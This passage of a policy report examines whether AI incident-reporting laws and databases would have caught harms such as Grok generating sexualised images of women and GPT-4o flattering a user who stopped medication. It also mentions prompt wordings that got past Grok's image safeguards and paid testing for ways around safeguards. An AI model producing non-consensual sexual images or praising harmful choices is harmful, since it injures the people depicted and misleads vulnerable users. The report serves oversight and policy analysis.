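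Under the EU code, Grok's images could plausibly have counted as a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The duty to report such breaches did not yet exist when 404 Media published its article. If it had, and xAI had become aware of the images that day, its report would have been due by 21 May 2025. The duty existed by December, although it is unclear whether it covered Grok's image model. The companies say they became aware of the problem on 28 December, which would have made the report due on 12 January 2026, four days after the paywall and two days before the block. xAI could therefore have met the deadline without changing anything during the worst of the surge.

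The Take It Down Act would not have stopped the surge either. Its removal rule took effect four months too late, and it applies to one image at a time, while Grok was posting roughly 8,300 sexualised images of women an hour. The law also defines an intimate image as one showing nudity or sexual conduct, which excludes most pictures of women in bikinis. The rule would have required X to take down nude images that people reported, but it would not have required xAI to change the tool that produced them.

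A new EU ban fits the case much better. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may put an AI system on the market if it lacks reasonable safeguards and its design makes non-consensual sexual images of real people a foreseeable and reproducible result. The law also requires those safeguards to "correct observed or reported misuse", so a developer that ignores a credible report risks selling a banned product. The European Parliament added the ban to the Commission's proposal during negotiations, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

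The ban doesn't set a number of days for correcting misuse, and like the American law it covers images of "intimate parts", so Grok's bikini pictures may be outside it. Enforcement could also be slow. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), only the AI Office now supervises AI built into very large platforms such as X. If a national regulator asks the office to act, it has up to four months to say whether it will. Once it acts, its powers include fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned system and daily penalties for not complying with its orders.

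For GPT-4o, a reporting deadline would have mattered mainly because of the duties that followed the first report. The delighted emails of March 2025 described no harm, so no rule would have required OpenAI to report them. In late April, one user claimed to have stopped taking medication, and ChatGPT praised them for it. If the code had applied and OpenAI's staff had suspected serious harm, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 12 May, two weeks after the rollback began. It would also have had to analyse the cause and keep the AI Office informed, and the office could have asked whether the restored version had the same fault.

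Brooks's emails to the support desk would have been a stronger trigger, because the code explicitly includes harm to mental health. A report in mid-June would have come about two months before OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI could have objected that Brooks lived in Canada, or that the harm to him was not serious enough.

### Harms below every threshold

The rules would not require a report for many of the harms in these cases, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, a delusion that stops short of serious illness, or a humiliating picture that shows no nudity. A user's violent chats also don't count as an incident if nobody has been hurt, and the company decides whether to call the police. Even the Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have met California's definition, because its eight deaths were below the threshold and the attack was not one of the listed kinds.

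Mengesha and colleagues argue that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. They found that, as of May 2026, no jurisdiction outside the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports. The EU does not require separate reports of near misses. Under the code, a developer includes any related near misses when it reports a serious incident, after harm has occurred.

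The field's open problems, according to Sidhu and colleagues, include how to count a harm spread thinly over many people and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If ChatGPT slightly worsens the condition of 100,000 people, each case may be too minor to report, though together the cases are a public health problem.

### Databases built from the news

Incident databases cover a wider range of harms than the laws do. The two best known are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor collects incidents from news stories, while the AI Incident Database also takes reports from the public and ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions.

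Neither database is likely to provide an early warning, because both depend heavily on journalists finding the problem first. In May 2025, for instance, no news outlet had yet reported Brooks's story, so a news-based database could not have included it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that a report can take days, weeks or even months to enter a database. They also consider the EU's deadlines too slow for emergencies, which may require information within hours or minutes.

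The databases are more useful for showing that a failure has happened before. For example, a developer about to release an image editor could look up what people did with earlier ones. Official reports could eventually provide better data, but the public will see little of it. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. California exempts its reports from public records requests and will instead publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027.

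### A standard way to report flaws

Outsiders who find a flaw in an AI model often have no good place to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three remedies borrowed from software security. The first is a standard flaw report that identifies the system and version, describes the problem and explains how to reproduce it. The second is a legal safe harbour, a promise by developers not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith and follow agreed rules. The third is a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company affected, since a trick that works on one model often works on others.

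These proposals would have helped Shane Jones. Microsoft told him to take his first report about the image generator to OpenAI. A coordinator could have sent it to both companies and recorded the date. Dubawa's list of wordings that still got Grok to undress women would also have made a good flaw report, because anyone could test them. A standard form would have helped Brooks less, because he could describe what had happened to him and supply the transcript but could not give anyone a short test that reproduced it.

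Under a safe harbour, a company can promise not to sue testers, but it can't make it legal to generate sexual images of children, so outsiders cannot freely test for one of the worst harms.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paid outsiders to look for ways around their safeguards against biological weapons, which is much narrower than accepting reports of any flaw. The EU code requires developers to tell outsiders how to report serious incidents, but not other flaws. California must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. Its emergency office must review reports from developers, but only "may" review those from the public. There still seems to be no shared centre that handles flaws for all the major developers.

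### Costs, secrecy and too many reports

One objection to mandatory reporting is that companies will protect themselves by reporting everything, as many do with suspected child abuse material. The number of reports could be large. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that there were 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations about suicide and self-harm in 2025, or 27 to 301 a day. The EU code reduces the problem by letting a developer combine similar incidents in one report. California's definition is so narrow that too few reports seem a more likely problem than too many.

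The Take It Down Act carries a greater risk of overreaction. A platform with 48 hours to act may find it safer to delete a picture than to check the complaint, and civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have warned that people will use false complaints to remove lawful material. Requiring more proof from people who complain would reduce this abuse, but it would also delay removals for real victims, for whom even 48 hours is a long time.

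Small developers worry about the cost of compliance. The state laws largely avoid imposing that cost on them, because they cover only very large models and their fines apply only to large companies. The EU's ban on sexual images made without consent doesn't exempt small firms, and it shouldn't, because a small firm can easily run an undressing app.

Companies also fear that reports will disclose trade secrets or help people who sue them. The EU has partly addressed this concern by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Keeping reports confidential should make companies more candid, but it also stops outsiders from checking how long a company took to act. Publishing only the dates of the first signal, the report and the fix would let outsiders check this while revealing few secrets.

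An understaffed regulator could develop the same backlog as a developer's review team. The AI Office may hire outside experts and recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules, which should help. New York's office did not yet have a name when Davis Polk described it.

### Evidence from medicine and aviation

Evidence from other industries suggests that companies mostly meet reporting deadlines, but it is weaker evidence that deadlines make them fix problems sooner. American drug makers must report serious, unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days of learning about them. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) examined about 1.6 million of these reports and found that roughly 10% were late, including some 40,000 that involved a death. The study did not measure how long companies took to learn of the side effects, or compare delays before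 and after the rule existed.

An aviation accident shows more clearly what can happen when reports aren't shared. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976, the United States set up a voluntary, confidential national reporting system. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty.

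In 2001, Denmark made it compulsory to report aviation incidents and promised reporters confidentiality and protection from punishment. Its air traffic control service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Because both changes came together, it is impossible to tell from these figures which mattered more, and a rise in reports does not prove that anyone fixed the problems faster. Still, the size of the increase suggests that staff had known about many hazards they had not reported.

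California's law also protects employees who speak up, and it requires large developers to give anyone who uses their internal reporting channel a monthly update on the investigation. Jones never even got a tracking number. However, these protections apply only to staff whose job is to manage critical safety risks, and only to reports of catastrophic danger or violations of the law itself. They would not cover an engineer in another role who found that an image generator was sexualising women.
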